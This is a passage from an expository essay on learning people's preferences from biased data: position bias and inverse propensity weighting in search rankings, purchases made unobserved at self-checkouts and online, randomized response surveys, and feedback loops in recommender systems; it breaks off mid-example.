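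In a randomly ordered list, the hotels at the top are no better on average than those at the bottom, so any systematic difference in clicks must come from position. People clicked on a hotel about 4.4 percent of the times it appeared. The click rate was 6.2 percentage points higher for hotels in the top five positions than for similar hotels below position 20. But once someone had clicked on a hotel, its position had no detectable effect on whether they booked it. About 7 percent of clicks led to a booking, and the estimated difference in that rate between the top five positions and those below 20 was 0.01 percentage points, with a margin of error of about half a point.

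Position seems to have changed which hotels people looked into, but not how much they liked them. However, people who read as far as the twenty-fifth hotel may be unusually determined to book, which could hide a small disadvantage of being low on the list.

With Expedia's usual order, the top hotels got more clicks and also more bookings per click, presumably because they suited people better. An analyst with only these records would overestimate the effect of position. Ursu's dissertation puts the average effect of one position at $2.64, and the published 2018 version of *The Power of Rankings* puts it at $1.92. Studies without a random order had produced estimates as high as $35.

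Expedia released only searches with at least one click, and it included a disproportionate number that ended in a booking. The data therefore omit people who gave up on a random list without clicking, and we can't use them to estimate how often visitors in general click or book. Comparisons between positions within the random lists are less affected.

Ursu also tried to find out why position matters. People may find it tiring to read further, or they may assume that the site puts better hotels first. In most searches, Expedia reserved positions 5, 11, 17 and 23 for advertisements offering an unnamed hotel at a discount. An advertisement in position 5 pushes the fifth hotel into position 6, though it is still the fifth hotel listed. People clicked less often on hotels pushed down this way, which Ursu takes as evidence that effort matters. The test isn't conclusive, because a discount offer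 could also draw attention away from the hotel just below it.

### Examining and liking

Ursu's results fit a simple account in which people click on a listing if they examine it and find it appealing. In the position-based click model, $\theta_k$ is the share of people who examine position *k*, and $r_d$, the relevance of item *d*, is the share who would click on it if they examined it. The model assumes that the two are independent:

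$$P(\text{click on } d \text{ at position } k) = \theta_k \, r_d$$

Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *CLAX*, prefer the term "attractiveness" to the usual "relevance" because people click before they have seen what is behind the listing. A hotel with flattering photographs can have high attractiveness but few bookings.

Suppose 80 percent of people examine the position where hotel A appears, and 20 percent examine the position where hotel B appears. A gets 40 clicks per 100 showings and B gets 20. Relevance, the share of people examining a hotel who click on it, is then 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for A and 0.2/0.2 = 1.0 for B. B is more relevant than A, although it gets half as many clicks.

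The calculation requires the examination rates, which a click log doesn't contain. If 40 percent of people examined the lower position, the same clicks would imply that B's relevance was also 0.5. This is the same problem as in the vending machine example, with examination in place of stock.

The site can learn more by reversing the order of the two hotels for some randomly selected users. In the lower position, A gets 10 clicks per 100 showings instead of 40. Since A is the same hotel in both places, people must examine the lower position a quarter as often. B gets 80 clicks in the upper position, so it is twice as appealing as A.

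Swapping the two hotels reveals only the ratio between the positions' examination rates. Rates of 100 and 25 percent, with relevances of 0.4 for A and 0.8 for B, would produce the same clicks as rates of 80 and 20 percent with relevances of 0.5 and 1. Because B's relevance can't be more than 1, the rate for the upper position must be between 80 and 100 percent. The ratio is enough to put the hotels in the right order.

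### Inverse propensity weighting

In *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) apply inverse propensity weighting to search results by dividing each click by the examination rate for its position. In the hotel example, each of A's clicks counts as 1.25 and each of B's as 5, so A's 40 clicks become 50 and B's 20 become 100.

Joachims and colleagues use the weights to score a new order before showing it to anyone. The ideal score would add up the new positions of all the results that people wanted, so that a lower total is better. They estimate it from the results people clicked on in the old order:

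$$\hat\Delta = \sum_{d \text{ clicked}} \frac{\text{position of } d \text{ in the new order}}{\theta_{k(d)}}$$

Here $k(d)$ is the position of *d* in the old order. Suppose 100 people want a result that was in a position only 20 percent examine, and the new order puts it third. It should add 3 to the total for each person, or 300 in all. On average only 20 of them see it and click, but each click adds 3/0.2 = 15, which also comes to 300. In general, a result that someone wants adds its new position divided by $\theta$, with probability $\theta$, so the examination rate cancels out and the estimate is unbiased, or correct on average.

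Results without clicks add nothing, so the analyst never has to decide whether people disliked them or failed to see them. The method can also learn from a query that only one person has typed, whereas click models that estimate each result's relevance separately need the same query repeated many times. Accidental clicks do no lasting harm as long as people who examine a result are more likely to click it if they want it than if they don't. But each position that might hold a wanted result must have some chance of being examined, because results that nobody examines get no clicks to weight.

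Being right on average is little comfort when examination is rare. If an item with relevance *r* appears *n* times in a position with examination rate $\theta$, the variance of its estimated relevance is

$$\frac{r(1-\theta r)}{n\theta}$$

Suppose a hotel with a relevance of 0.5 appears 100 times in a position that 1 percent of people examine. There is a 61 percent chance that nobody clicks on it, in which case its estimated relevance is 0. A single click counts as 100 and gives an estimate of 1.0. Analysts often reduce this noise by setting a minimum examination rate, which is known as clipping. With a minimum of 10 percent, each click counts as 10 and the estimate varies much less, but it averages 0.05, a tenth of the true value.

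In simulations by Joachims and colleagues, unweighted training worked better than weighted training when there were few clicks. With more clicks, unweighted training hardly improved, while weighted training approached the quality of training on complete relevance ratings. Overestimating how often users examined the lower positions did little damage, but underestimating it could be harmful.

The researchers then tried the method on a working search engine for scientific articles. For seven days, they swapped the top result with one from a randomly chosen position among the first 21, and compared how often people clicked the original top result in each position. They estimated that people examined the least-read of these positions about 12 percent as often as the first. They then trained a new, weighted ranking on about 7,200 clicks collected over three weeks. To test it, they mixed its results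 with those of another ranking in a single list and recorded which ranking's results drew more clicks. The weighted ranking beat the engine's existing one on 87 queries, lost on 48 and tied on 83. Against a ranking trained on the same clicks without weights, it won on 95, lost on 60 and tied on 102.

### Tests on Baidu's search logs

A much larger test gave a less encouraging result. The Chinese search engine Baidu has released a log of more than 1.2 billion searches from April 2022, along with experts' ratings of documents for about 7,000 queries. Researchers can therefore train a ranking on clicks and compare it with the experts' ratings, which don't depend on where a document appeared.

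The team that released the Baidu data found that four standard corrections did no better than ignoring position. Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, showed that this comparison used preset examination rates that didn't come from Baidu's own data, and that all of its rankings scored worse than a random order. They repeated the work with new models and estimated the examination rates in four ways. All four estimates fell steeply down the page.

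Every correction they tested for this purpose made clicks easier to predict, but the rankings didn't consistently agree better with the experts. The table shows the results for language models they trained from scratch. The score rises as highly rated documents move towards the top, and a random order scores about 6.7.

| How the model learned from clicks | No correction | Inverse propensity weighting | Examination and relevance estimated together |
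|---|---|---|---|
| One result at a time | 7.25 | 6.30 | 7.46 |
| All results on a page compared | 8.48 | 7.45 | 7.80 |

Inverse propensity weighting lowered the score in both rows, and in the first it produced a ranking worse than random. For smaller models built on fixed descriptions of each document, the corrections made little difference. An untuned formula that matches words in the query to words in the document did better than every model the researchers trained on clicks.

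Hager and colleagues consider several explanations. The models learned only from the top ten results, whereas the experts also rated documents from much further down. Baidu's ranking may already have been so good that clicks on it could add little. Users may also prefer different results than the experts do, since the experts had to guess what each user was looking for. If so, the expert ratings are a poor test of whether a method has recovered users' preferences. The scientific search engine's users judged the new ranking themselves, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

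The researchers think the data could probably separate position from relevance, because their four estimates of the examination rates agreed. But they note that Baidu probably didn't move documents between positions at random. If Baidu moved a document up for people who were more likely to want it, its extra clicks at the top would partly reflect their taste. All four estimates used the same log, so they could agree and still share this error.

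Some later work suggests that earlier models of how people read a page were too simple. *CLAX*, by Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, describes software that can train click models on more than a billion Baidu searches in about two hours on a single graphics processor. The software includes models in which people read from the top and may stop once satisfied, and others in which whether people look at a result also depends on where they last clicked. Some of these models produced better rankings than the usual method, which estimates one effect for position and another for relevance.

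### When every result keeps its place

That usual method is a two-tower model. One part of it predicts relevance from a description of the item, the other predicts the effect of position, and the model adds the two before converting the total into a click probability:

$$P(\text{click}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_k + g_d)}}$$

After training, the site discards the position effect $b_k$ and ranks items by $g_d$.

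Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025) work out in *Unidentified and Confounded?* when an analyst can use clicks to separate how much people like a hotel from the effect of its position. If each hotel only ever appears in one position, the analyst can add 1 to the relevance of every hotel shown in position 3 and subtract 1 from the effect of position 3 without changing any click probability. The analyst can do the same for any other position with a different number, so the clicks don't determine which hotels people like more.

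Moving hotels between positions separates how much people like a hotel from the effect of its position, and not every hotel has to appear in every position. If hotel A appears in positions 1 and 2, and hotel B in positions 2 and 3, the analyst can compare all three positions. The method works as long as a chain of such overlaps connects every position on the page. The analyst still can't determine a single number added to all the relevance scores, but it doesn't affect their order.

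A fixed order can also be enough to estimate the effect of position if similar items appear in different positions. If two nearly identical hotels always appear first and second, the difference in their clicks is mostly due to position. This method works only if relevance changes smoothly with the recorded features. The more features the analyst records, the harder it is to find two hotels that are alike, and a large neural network may give quite different scores to hotels that differ only slightly.

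In simulations with a million searches, the models that used features recovered the true position effects even when the order never changed. A model with a separate relevance score for each document failed until the researchers swapped the positions of some documents.

Most click models report a single best estimate, which doesn't show whether other values would fit equally well. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026), in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, instead estimate a range of plausible values for each examination rate and relevance. They acknowledge that their training method could, in theory, shrink every range to a single point, and they treat the ranges as a rough guide. The method treats the ranges as independent, although the uncertainties are linked. In the earlier hotel example, the upper position's examination rate could be 80 percent and A's relevance 0.5, or they could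 be 100 percent and 0.4, but 100 percent and 0.5 together would predict too many clicks.

### Learning from a ranking that is already good

*Unidentified and Confounded?* shows that learning from the logs of a good ranking doesn't in itself harm two-tower models, although several studies had found that they did worse when the ranking was better. If the model describes clicks correctly and the data can separate position from relevance, the order in which the site displayed the items doesn't affect the final estimates, given enough clicks. This matters to search companies, because otherwise each improvement to their results would make their data less useful.

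The model misjudges the effect of position when its errors about hotels' appeal are related to position. Suppose a travel site ranks hotels with many returning guests higher, but the analyst has no data on returning guests. The hotels at the top will get more clicks than their recorded features predict. The model attributes some of these extra clicks to position, which makes the top hotels look less appealing than they are. The error is worse if the site follows its ranking strictly, because the same hotels are always at the top.

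Hager and colleagues confirmed this in simulations where the site ranked documents using 136 features and the model had only 100 of them. The estimates were somewhat wrong even when the order was random, and they got worse as the order became more fixed. Some earlier studies had accidentally created the same problem when they simulated a good ranking by sorting documents by expert rating, which their models' features couldn't fully predict.

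The best remedy is to give the model the missing information. If that isn't possible, the researchers suggest weighting each record by the inverse of the chance that the site would show that document in that position. The weights used by Joachims and colleagues depend instead on whether people examine a position. The new weights reduced the extra error when the site sometimes shuffled its results, but made no difference when the order was fixed, because there are no records to weight for a document in a position where it never appears.

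### When examination depends on the other results

The position-based model also assumes that people are equally likely to examine a position whatever appears above it. *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (Ma, 2026) drops this assumption. In Ma's model, reading each result takes some effort, and what a person finds affects what she expects from the rest of the page. She stops after an excellent result because she has what she wants, and she may stop after a very poor one because she concludes that the rest won't be worth reading. She is more likely to continue after a mediocre result.

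Weights based on position alone can rank hotels wrongly when the chance that people examine a hotel depends on the quality of the one above it. Suppose 10 percent of people examine the second hotel when the first is excellent and 60 percent do when the first is mediocre. If both cases are equally common, the average examination rate for the second position is 35 percent. Hotel C has a relevance of 0.6 and always appears below an excellent hotel, so it gets 6 clicks per 100 showings. Hotel D has a relevance of 0.3 and always appears below a mediocre one, so it gets 18. Dividing by the average rate gives C a relevance of 0.17 and D 0.51, which reverses their true order.

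Ma treats where people stop reading as evidence in its own right. On Baidu's logs, a model trained on how far people read agreed with the experts more closely than comparable models trained on clicks from the same searches. The logs contained information about relevance that the click models had missed, so disagreement between users and experts can't be the whole explanation for the earlier results. But a person may stop at the first result because she is happy with it or because she has given up. A later purchase or booking can help distinguish these cases in a way that more data on how far people read can't.

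In the model, a good ranking produces poor data for another reason. The better the top results are, the less often people look further, so the site's operators rarely find out that they have placed something too low, and retraining on the same kind of log can preserve the mistake.

### Wines that customers did not buy

An online shop often has no record of what its customers examined, or even of what it showed them. In their wine study, Chen and colleagues try to apply inverse propensity weighting without such a record. They use 311,089 transactions by 23,721 customers of a Taiwanese retailer between 2021 and 2024, and group the wines by region, grape and price.

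When a customer buys category A and never B, the researchers count this as a preference for A. They call the comparison "observable" if the customer had the chance to consider both. To estimate how likely this is, they give each category *j* a probability $\pi_j$ that depends on its region, grape and price, and assume that the comparison between categories *j* and *k* is observable with probability $\pi_j \pi_k$. They then weight each recorded preference by $1/(\pi_j \pi_k)$.

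The retailer's data don't show which wines each customer considered, so the researchers count a pair as observable whenever the customer bought exactly one of the two. A customer who bought A and never saw B therefore counts as having considered both, but a customer who considered both and bought both or neither does not.

These counts can't separate exposure from taste. Suppose half of all customers see wine X and 10 percent of those buy it, while 10 percent see wine Y and half of those buy it. Each wine sells to 5 percent of customers. If purchases of different wines are unrelated, X and Y also appear in equally many "observable" pairs with any third wine. A correction for exposure should favor Y much more than X, but the purchases provide no basis for doing so.

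The researchers use a wine's region, grape and price to predict both observability and taste, so these features don't help separate the two. If customers buy a lot of Bordeaux, they may like it or the shop may promote it heavily. The wine data include nothing like the distance and crowding that Agarwal and Somaini used to separate patients' preferences from clinics' refusals.

The multiplication rule also fits these counts badly. Suppose 20 percent of customers buy a popular wine, 1 percent buy each of two obscure ones, and the purchases are unrelated. About 20.6 percent of customers will buy exactly one wine from a popular-obscure pair, and about 2 percent will buy exactly one from the obscure pair. Each obscure wine needs a probability of about 0.14 to match the 2 percent. The popular wine would then need an impossible probability of almost 1.5 to match the 20.6 percent.

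Even with correct weights, Chen and colleagues' method would have a deeper problem. It treats a missing purchase as a rejection, so a wine the customer never saw loses the comparison. Joachims and colleagues avoid this by counting only clicks, so a result nobody saw adds nothing to their estimate. Weighting can make up for missing comparisons, but some of the comparisons Chen and colleagues record are false, and giving more weight to those involving obscure wines can magnify the error.

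When the researchers used the finished model to predict which new categories customers would buy, its first suggestion was right 4.1 percent of the time, compared with 3.0 percent for recommending the most popular category. But they don't report results for the same model without weights, so the improvement may come entirely from personalisation. The test purchases also came from the same shop in the same weeks, when customers presumably saw much the same promotions, so a model that confused taste with exposure could still predict them well.

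To learn which wines customers would choose if they saw them all, the retailer would need to log what each customer's screen showed and sometimes vary it at random. It could then use this data, rather than the purchases meant to reveal customers' taste, to estimate how often they see each wine.

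## Liquor counters and pizza orders: purchases that change when nobody is listening

A customer might not ask for the wine she wants because she would have to say its French name to a clerk. Before 1989, customers of Systembolaget, the Swedish state monopoly on wine, spirits and strong beer, ordered everything at a counter. They chose from a printed menu, then said the name or pointed to it, and a clerk fetched the bottle from a storeroom.

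Systembolaget then experimented with self-service. It chose 14 fairly isolated towns with one store each and matched them into seven pairs with similar populations, economies and alcohol sales. Between 1991 and 1995, it converted one randomly selected store in each pair to self-service. In *The Effect of Social Interaction on Economic Transactions*, Goldfarb, McDevitt and colleagues (2014) used the stores' monthly sales to find out which products benefited from the change. Prices didn't change, the stores had instructions to keep much the same range, and Swedish law banned advertising for almost everything they sold.

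The researchers classed a name as hard to pronounce if the menu gave a phonetic spelling. It did so for 78 percent of French products and 4 percent of Swedish ones. Total sales in the converted stores rose by about 20 percent compared with the stores that kept their counters. Products with hard names had made up about a fifth of sales, and their share rose by 1.7 percentage points, or 8.4 percent. Other versions of the calculation gave increases of 0.8 to 4.4 points.

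Self-service also lets people browse, so a customer might notice an obscure Burgundy on the shelf that she had missed on the menu. Goldfarb and colleagues tried to rule this out by adjusting for how far sales had spread to less popular products in general. They also repeated the analysis without French products, and then with only short names, which are easier to remember. Products with hard-to-pronounce names still gained share each time.

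Goldfarb and colleagues also found that the increase came entirely from products that had not been popular in the mid-1980s. They argue that customers had already learned to pronounce the popular ones. But easier browsing would also help unfamiliar products most, so this result fits both explanations. Olden (2018), in *What Do You Buy When No One's Watching?*, objects that the study can't rule out easier browsing, or a fear of being misheard and getting the wrong bottle. Goldfarb and colleagues accept that they can't rule out the fear of being misheard, but they would still count it as a drawback of dealing with a person.

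### Double bacon

Goldfarb and colleagues' second case is a pizza delivery restaurant that added online ordering in January 2009. The records cover 160,168 orders from 56,283 households. They measured an item's complexity by counting instructions, so a plain large pizza counts as 1, a pepperoni pizza as 2, and a pizza with pepperoni on one half and sausage on the other as 3.

People who like elaborate pizzas may also prefer to order online, so the researchers compared online and phone orders from the same household. They used 2,030 households that had ordered at least ten times, including both before and after the website opened. Items ordered online had, on average, 14.6 percent more instructions and 3 percent more calories than those ordered by phone. The table shows how these differences varied with the kind of order.

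| Orders compared | Extra instructions per item online | Extra calories per item online |
|---|---|---|
| All orders | 0.39 | 52 |
| Orders with a coupon | 0.42 | 118 |
| Orders for one item | 0.46 | 82 |
| Orders for one small pizza | 0.51 | 4 |
| Orders for six or more items | −0.01 | −168 |

The differences in the last row, and the 4 calories for small pizzas, could easily be due to chance.

The second row matters because a website shows customers toppings they might otherwise forget. The restaurant attached its coupons to printed menus, so anyone using a coupon probably had the full list of toppings, and the difference between online and phone orders remained. Customers who had used the website also went back to simpler, lower-calorie orders when they next phoned. They would have had little reason to do that if the website had only taught them what was available.

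The last row concerns groups. Website orders were more complex for single items but not for large orders, which counts against the explanation that several friends were each entering their own toppings. Goldfarb and colleagues suggest that in a large group, the friends' presence matters more than the clerk's.

Online orders also contained more double toppings, even though "double bacon" is easy to say and hard to mishear. Complicated orders may be easier to click than to dictate, but that would not readily explain this increase. Double and triple portions of bacon increased more than ten times as much as those of vegetables. Households whose earlier phone orders had included cancelled items, a rough sign of mistakes, were no more likely to start ordering online.

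Comparing a household with itself doesn't remove every difference, because the same family may use the website on evenings when it wants something elaborate. Goldfarb and colleagues say this would hardly change their interpretation, since the website would still be making such orders easier. But it matters for inferring preferences, because if the family would have ordered the same pizza by phone, the clerk wasn't inhibiting them. The restaurant could test this by closing its website on randomly selected evenings and comparing all its orders on those evenings with those on other evenings.

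### Checkouts, kiosks and plain boxes

Supermarket customers choose from the same shelves whether or not a cashier scans their shopping, and they don't have to ask for anything by name. Olden used records from 14 shops in a Scandinavian chain, two of which installed self-checkouts. He measured how the difference between sales of potentially embarrassing products and sales of milk, baby products and cleaning supplies changed in those two shops, and compared that with the change in the other twelve. Sales of the potentially embarrassing products rose by 10 to 15 percent, mainly because people bought more sweets, crisps, soft drinks, ready meals and alcohol.

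This evidence is only suggestive, because it covers just two converted shops and sales trends differed somewhat before they changed. It is also a little surprising that alcohol was among the products that gained, because an employee had to come over and check the age of anyone buying it.

Cardinali, Lusher, Taylor and Villas-Boas studied an American supermarket chain that introduced self-checkout between 2008 and 2011. Shoppers took 19 percent of all items to self-checkout, but 42 percent of condoms and 43 percent of pregnancy tests, according to the University of Illinois' *Consumers prefer self-checkout when buying stigmatized products, study shows*. They did so even though transactions with a cashier were on average 100 seconds shorter. The researchers estimate that shoppers value this privacy at 8.5 cents' worth of their time, according to the abstract reproduced in The Dangerous Economist's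 *Does automation reduce stigma?* (2025).

The study describes the effect on total sales of some of these products as "positive but noisy". Sales of condoms rose, but sales of period products didn't, perhaps because people buy those no matter who is watching. The study is therefore good evidence that shoppers prefer to buy condoms unobserved, but much weaker evidence that a cashier's presence had kept them from buying any.

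An online pharmacy has no cashier, but neighbours and relatives may see the parcel. *Unboxing Privacy* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) studied a large Asian online pharmacy that began offering free plain packaging in 2018. The researchers compared 24,732 customers who used it with non-users whose earlier behaviour was similar, and estimated that the packaging raised orders by about 20 percent, mostly for sensitive products. But customers had to request the packaging when they ordered, so someone who had begun to order more, perhaps because of a new illness, had more chances to request it. Matching customers on earlier behaviour can't fully correct for that.

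Fast-food kiosks change several things at once. The University of Hamburg's *Human or machine* (2023) describes two studies in which customers spent 14 and 16 percent more at a kiosk than at the counter, and their orders contained 32 percent more sugar. Karen Gedenk, who led the research, thinks people feel less judged at a kiosk, but she also points out that kiosks consistently offer extra products. Kiosk users are still visible to the queue, and Temple University (2024) reports a study by Lu Lu and Wangoo Lee in which they felt more stress and ordered less food when a line formed behind them.

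### Hidden likes on X

On 12 June 2024, the social network X stopped showing people which posts other users had liked, though the author of a post could still see who liked it. If embarrassment had been holding people back, likes should have risen for posts that are awkward to support publicly.

Chuai, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content*, using 153,704 posts with 324 million likes. They compared posts by politicians, political influencers, sex workers and people classed as extremists with posts by actors, singers, gamers and technology influencers, from eight weeks before the change to four weeks after. Likes for the riskier accounts rose by an estimated 1 percent relative to the others, with a confidence interval from -2.3 to 4.4 percent. The researchers set the threshold for a meaningful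 effect at 1 percent and conclude that there was none, but the interval doesn't exclude a rise of 3 or 4 percent.

They also asked 203 users how likely they would be to like posts on various topics, on a scale from 0 to 100. For six controversial topics, the average rating was 3 to 5 points higher when likes were private. On abortion, for example, it rose from 35.5 to 40.3. If we read these ratings as probabilities, likes for such posts should have risen by 8 to 13 percent.

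Chuai and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the usual gap between what people intend and what they do. Another possible reason is that many people didn't know about the change, since 46 percent of the participants first heard of it from the survey. If only half of users knew, we would expect a rise of about 4 to 7 percent, and the lower end of that range is only just compatible with the data.

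A second comparison puts a tighter limit on any effect. It measured likes against reposts of the same posts, since reposts stayed public. Likes for the risky accounts fell by an estimated 1 percent relative to reposts, and the interval excludes a rise of more than 0.5 percent. This comparison could understate an increase if extra likes led X to show a post to more people, who then reposted it. Even so, the study is the largest of those described here, and it gives no sign that people had been withholding many likes because others could see them.

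### Asking without learning who said yes

People who hide something from a cashier may also hide it from an interviewer. Randomized response, a technique Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, lets them answer truthfully without revealing whether the sensitive statement applies to them.

Suppose the statement is "I have gone without something I needed because of who was watching." Each respondent draws a card that the interviewer never sees. Three quarters of the cards carry this statement, and the rest carry its negation, that the respondent has never done so. The respondent says only whether the statement on the card is true.

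Let *π* be the share of people for whom the sensitive statement is true, and *p* the probability of drawing it. A person can say yes in two ways, so the share of yes answers is

$$\lambda = p\pi + (1-p)(1-\pi) = (1-p) + (2p-1)\pi$$

Solving for *π* gives the estimator

$$\hat\pi = \frac{\hat\lambda - (1-p)}{2p-1}$$

If *p* = 0.75 and 40 percent of people say yes, the estimate is (0.40 − 0.25)/0.50 = 0.30, or 30 percent. We can check this with 1,000 people. Of the 300 for whom the statement is true, 225 draw it and say yes. Of the other 700, 175 draw the negation and say yes, which brings the total to 400, or 40 percent of the 1,000.

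A person who says yes has given little away, because the statement is true of only 225 of those 400, or 56 percent. The price of this protection is precision. With 1,000 respondents, the standard error is

$$\frac{\sqrt{\lambda(1-\lambda)/n}}{2p-1} = \frac{\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6/1000}}{0.5} \approx 0.031$$

or 3.1 percentage points, compared with 1.4 if everyone had answered a direct question honestly. Matching that precision would take more than four times as many people. Moving *p* closer to one half protects respondents better but makes the estimate noisier, and at exactly one half the answers contain no information at all.

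The formula also assumes that people follow the instructions. If a tenth of them distrust the procedure and say no regardless of their card, only 36 percent say yes and the estimate falls to 22 percent. Careless answers can cause the opposite error. Suppose the statement is true of nobody, but a tenth of respondents answer at random. Then 27.5 percent say yes instead of 25, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the statement is true of 5 percent of people.

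In a list experiment, half the respondents see four harmless statements, and the other half see the same four plus the sensitive one. Everyone reports only how many are true of them. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.3, the sensitive statement is true of about 30 percent of people. Anyone who answers "five" reveals that the sensitive statement is true of them, so researchers try to choose harmless statements that rarely all apply to one person. The estimate is also imprecise. If people's totals have a standard deviation of 1, its standard error with 1,000 respondents is about 6 percentage points.

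Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2015) tested both methods on a sensitive vote for which they knew the official result. Both came closer to it than direct questions did, and randomized response was less biased than the list experiment. But a total can be accurate even when individual answers are wrong, because some people may conceal their vote while a similar number of others give false positives. Researchers quoted in a World Bank blog post argue that a proper test must compare each person's answer with the truth about that person. They also warn against assuming that the method with the highest estimate gets the most honest answers. The example of careless answers shows that this assumption can be wrong.

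### Which choice to believe

Even a perfect survey would reveal only what people do when nobody is watching, which may not be what they think they should do. In an earlier draft of the pizza study, Goldfarb, McDevitt and colleagues (2013) count the more complex, higher-calorie online orders as a gain in consumer surplus. This assumes that customers prefer what they order in private and that dealing with a clerk keeps them from ordering it.

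A restaurant could have identical records for two customers who order a plain pizza by phone and double bacon online, even though they want different things. Ana sees nothing wrong with double bacon but is afraid of what the clerk will think, so her online order is the better guide to what she wants. Ben is trying to lose weight, and having to say "double bacon" out loud makes him notice that he is about to break his own rule. His phone order is the better guide because it reflects a standard he holds himself to.

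The product sometimes makes one explanation more plausible. Hardly anyone has a principle against wines that are difficult to pronounce, so if a customer buys one as soon as she can take it off the shelf herself, she probably wanted it before. With food, either explanation could be right. Likes are even harder to interpret, because liking a post in public also tells other people something. A man may laugh at a cruel joke and believe it would be wrong to encourage it. If he likes it only when nobody can see, that shows what amuses him, but his public silence may be closer to his considered view.

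The settings people choose for themselves are also some evidence of what they prefer. A shopper who accepts a slower checkout to buy condoms in private shows that she wants to make that purchase unobserved. If Ben phones in his order because he orders too much online, he shows that he wants someone to hear it. But he may also open the website because he is hungry and would rather not be stopped, so it would be better to ask him at some other time which order he would like to have placed. He would need to answer anonymously, or he might just give the respectable answer. And if he has no single underlying ranking, as some critics of default research argue, he may sincerely give different answers before and after dinner.

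### Telling a chatbot

Someone typing to a chatbot may feel unobserved because it can't pass on what they say to their neighbours. They may still worry about a record, since the company that runs the chatbot may keep the conversation.

Removing the human listener can make people more forthcoming. Goldfarb and colleagues cite a medical trial in which patients were more willing to report domestic abuse on an electronic questionnaire than in an interview. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) suggests that people may find it easy to confide in chatbots they use for company because they feel anonymous and don't expect to be judged. Of the conversations in which users disclosed the most, 60.8 percent involved emotional distress, 18.0 percent suicidal thoughts and 17.5 percent substance use.

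These figures show that some people tell chatbots very private things, but not that people tell chatbots more than they would tell a friend. People who are already unhappy may also be more likely to seek out a companion chatbot and have more distress to disclose.

Researchers can isolate the effect of the listener by asking the same people similar questions with different listeners. *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics* (2025) reports experiments in which 114 participants talked about matters such as money, relationships and health to a person, a humanoid robot and a smart speaker. The researchers recorded every answer, so the design can't separate the effect of the listener from any effect of knowing that a record exists.

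To measure the effect of storage, a company could keep the chatbot the same and randomly assign users to conversations that it stores or deletes, telling them which. It couldn't read the deleted conversations to see what people had added, but it could ask both groups afterwards, by randomized response, whether they had held something back. Suppose it surveys 1,000 people in each group with the cards described above, and 40 percent say yes when the company stores the conversation and 35 percent when it doesn't. Then an estimated 30 percent held something back when the conversation was stored, and 20 percent when it was deleted. The difference of 10 points has a standard error of about 4, so the company could be fairly confident that storage made people more guarded.

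The chatbot would still lack the information its users left out. A woman who asks about her headaches may not mention how much she drinks, so the chatbot may suggest buying new glasses. If she thanks it and closes the window, the log will show a question about headaches and a satisfied user.

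## Recommender systems: learning from choices the system itself arranged

A recommender system selects which films, videos, posts or products each person sees. People choose from that selection, and the operator uses their choices to train the system for future selections. Researchers call this a feedback loop. Unlike the limits set by an empty shelf or a full clinic, the limits on choice here come from the system's earlier predictions about what people like. A wrong prediction can therefore prevent the system from collecting the data that would correct it.

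### An early lead

Suppose 10 percent of people click on video A when they see it, and 10 percent click on video B. A site shows each video to 50 people, and A happens to get six clicks while B gets four. This isn't unusual, because when two equally liked videos get ten clicks between them, one gets more than the other about three times in four.

The site now shows only A. After another 1,000 visitors, A has about 106 clicks and B still has 4, so a system that learns from click totals would rate A more than 26 times as popular as B.

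Dividing clicks by showings removes most of this error. A's rate is 106/1,050, or 10.1 percent, and B's is 4/50, or 8 percent. But more showings of A would leave B's estimate at 8 percent, so a site that always shows the video with the higher rate will never show B again, even if B is the better video and 12 percent of people would click on it. Inverse propensity weighting can't fix this, because there are no new showings of B to weight.

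If the site instead shows B to one visitor in twenty, the next 1,000 visitors add about 50 showings and five clicks. B's observed click rate rises to 9 percent and continues towards 10. Without such showings, the site corrects its overestimates but not its underestimates, because it gathers more data on videos that look better than they are and stops showing those that look worse than they are.

### Simulating the loop

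Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated communities of 100 users with known tastes. Ten new items appeared in each round, and every user picked one item they hadn't picked before. Users already knew, on average, 98 percent of an item's value to them, but an item ranked tenth had to look about six times as good as the one ranked first to be picked ahead of it.

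The researchers tested four kinds of recommender. One ranked items by popularity, one matched them to users by their attributes, one relied on the choices of a user's friends, and one inferred hidden dimensions of taste from everyone's past choices (matrix factorization). They compared these with a random order and with an ideal order based on each user's true tastes. In some runs they trained each system once, after 50 rounds, and followed it for 50 more. In others they started training after 10 rounds and retrained in each of the remaining 90.

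The researchers measured how similar two users' choices were by dividing the number of items both had picked by the number at least one had picked. Two users who each picked ten items, four of them the same, score 4/16, or 0.25. People with similar tastes should overlap somewhat, so the researchers subtracted the overlap that the ideal order produced.

After a single round of training, the excess overlap was small and soon faded. With repeated training, every system except the random order made similar users' choices more alike than the ideal order did. This excess kept growing without a matching gain in utility (how much users valued what they picked). Randomly paired users also became more alike, especially when the system ranked items by popularity.

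Users who got less utility than they would have under the ideal order generally had more excess overlap with their nearest neighbour. The loop may have pushed them towards other people's favourites, but a system that estimates unusual tastes poorly could also produce both the lower utility and the excess overlap without one causing the other.

The simulation shows that retraining on a system's own results is enough to make people's choices more alike than their tastes alone would make them. The size of the simulated effect depends on the invented tastes and the assumed pull of the top positions, so it can't establish how large the effect is on a real platform. The simulated users also had no outside option, so they couldn't respond to poor recommendations by closing the app. Because their tastes were fixed, the simulation can't show whether recommendations change what people like.

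### Menus that depend on taste

Even a complete log can mislead when the options shown depend on people's tastes, as they did on the food-delivery platform that showed expensive sushi mainly to sushi lovers. Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson call this choice set confounding (*Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, 2021).

In their example, cat people choose a cat over a dog three times in four, and dog people do the reverse. Nobody ever chooses a fish. Suppose 400 cat people and 1,200 dog people visit a pet site, which mostly offers fish to the dog people.

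| Menu | Cat people who see it | Dog people who see it | Visitors who choose a dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, dog | 300 | 300 | 300 of 600 (50%) |
| Cat, dog, fish | 100 | 900 | 700 of 1,000 (70%) |

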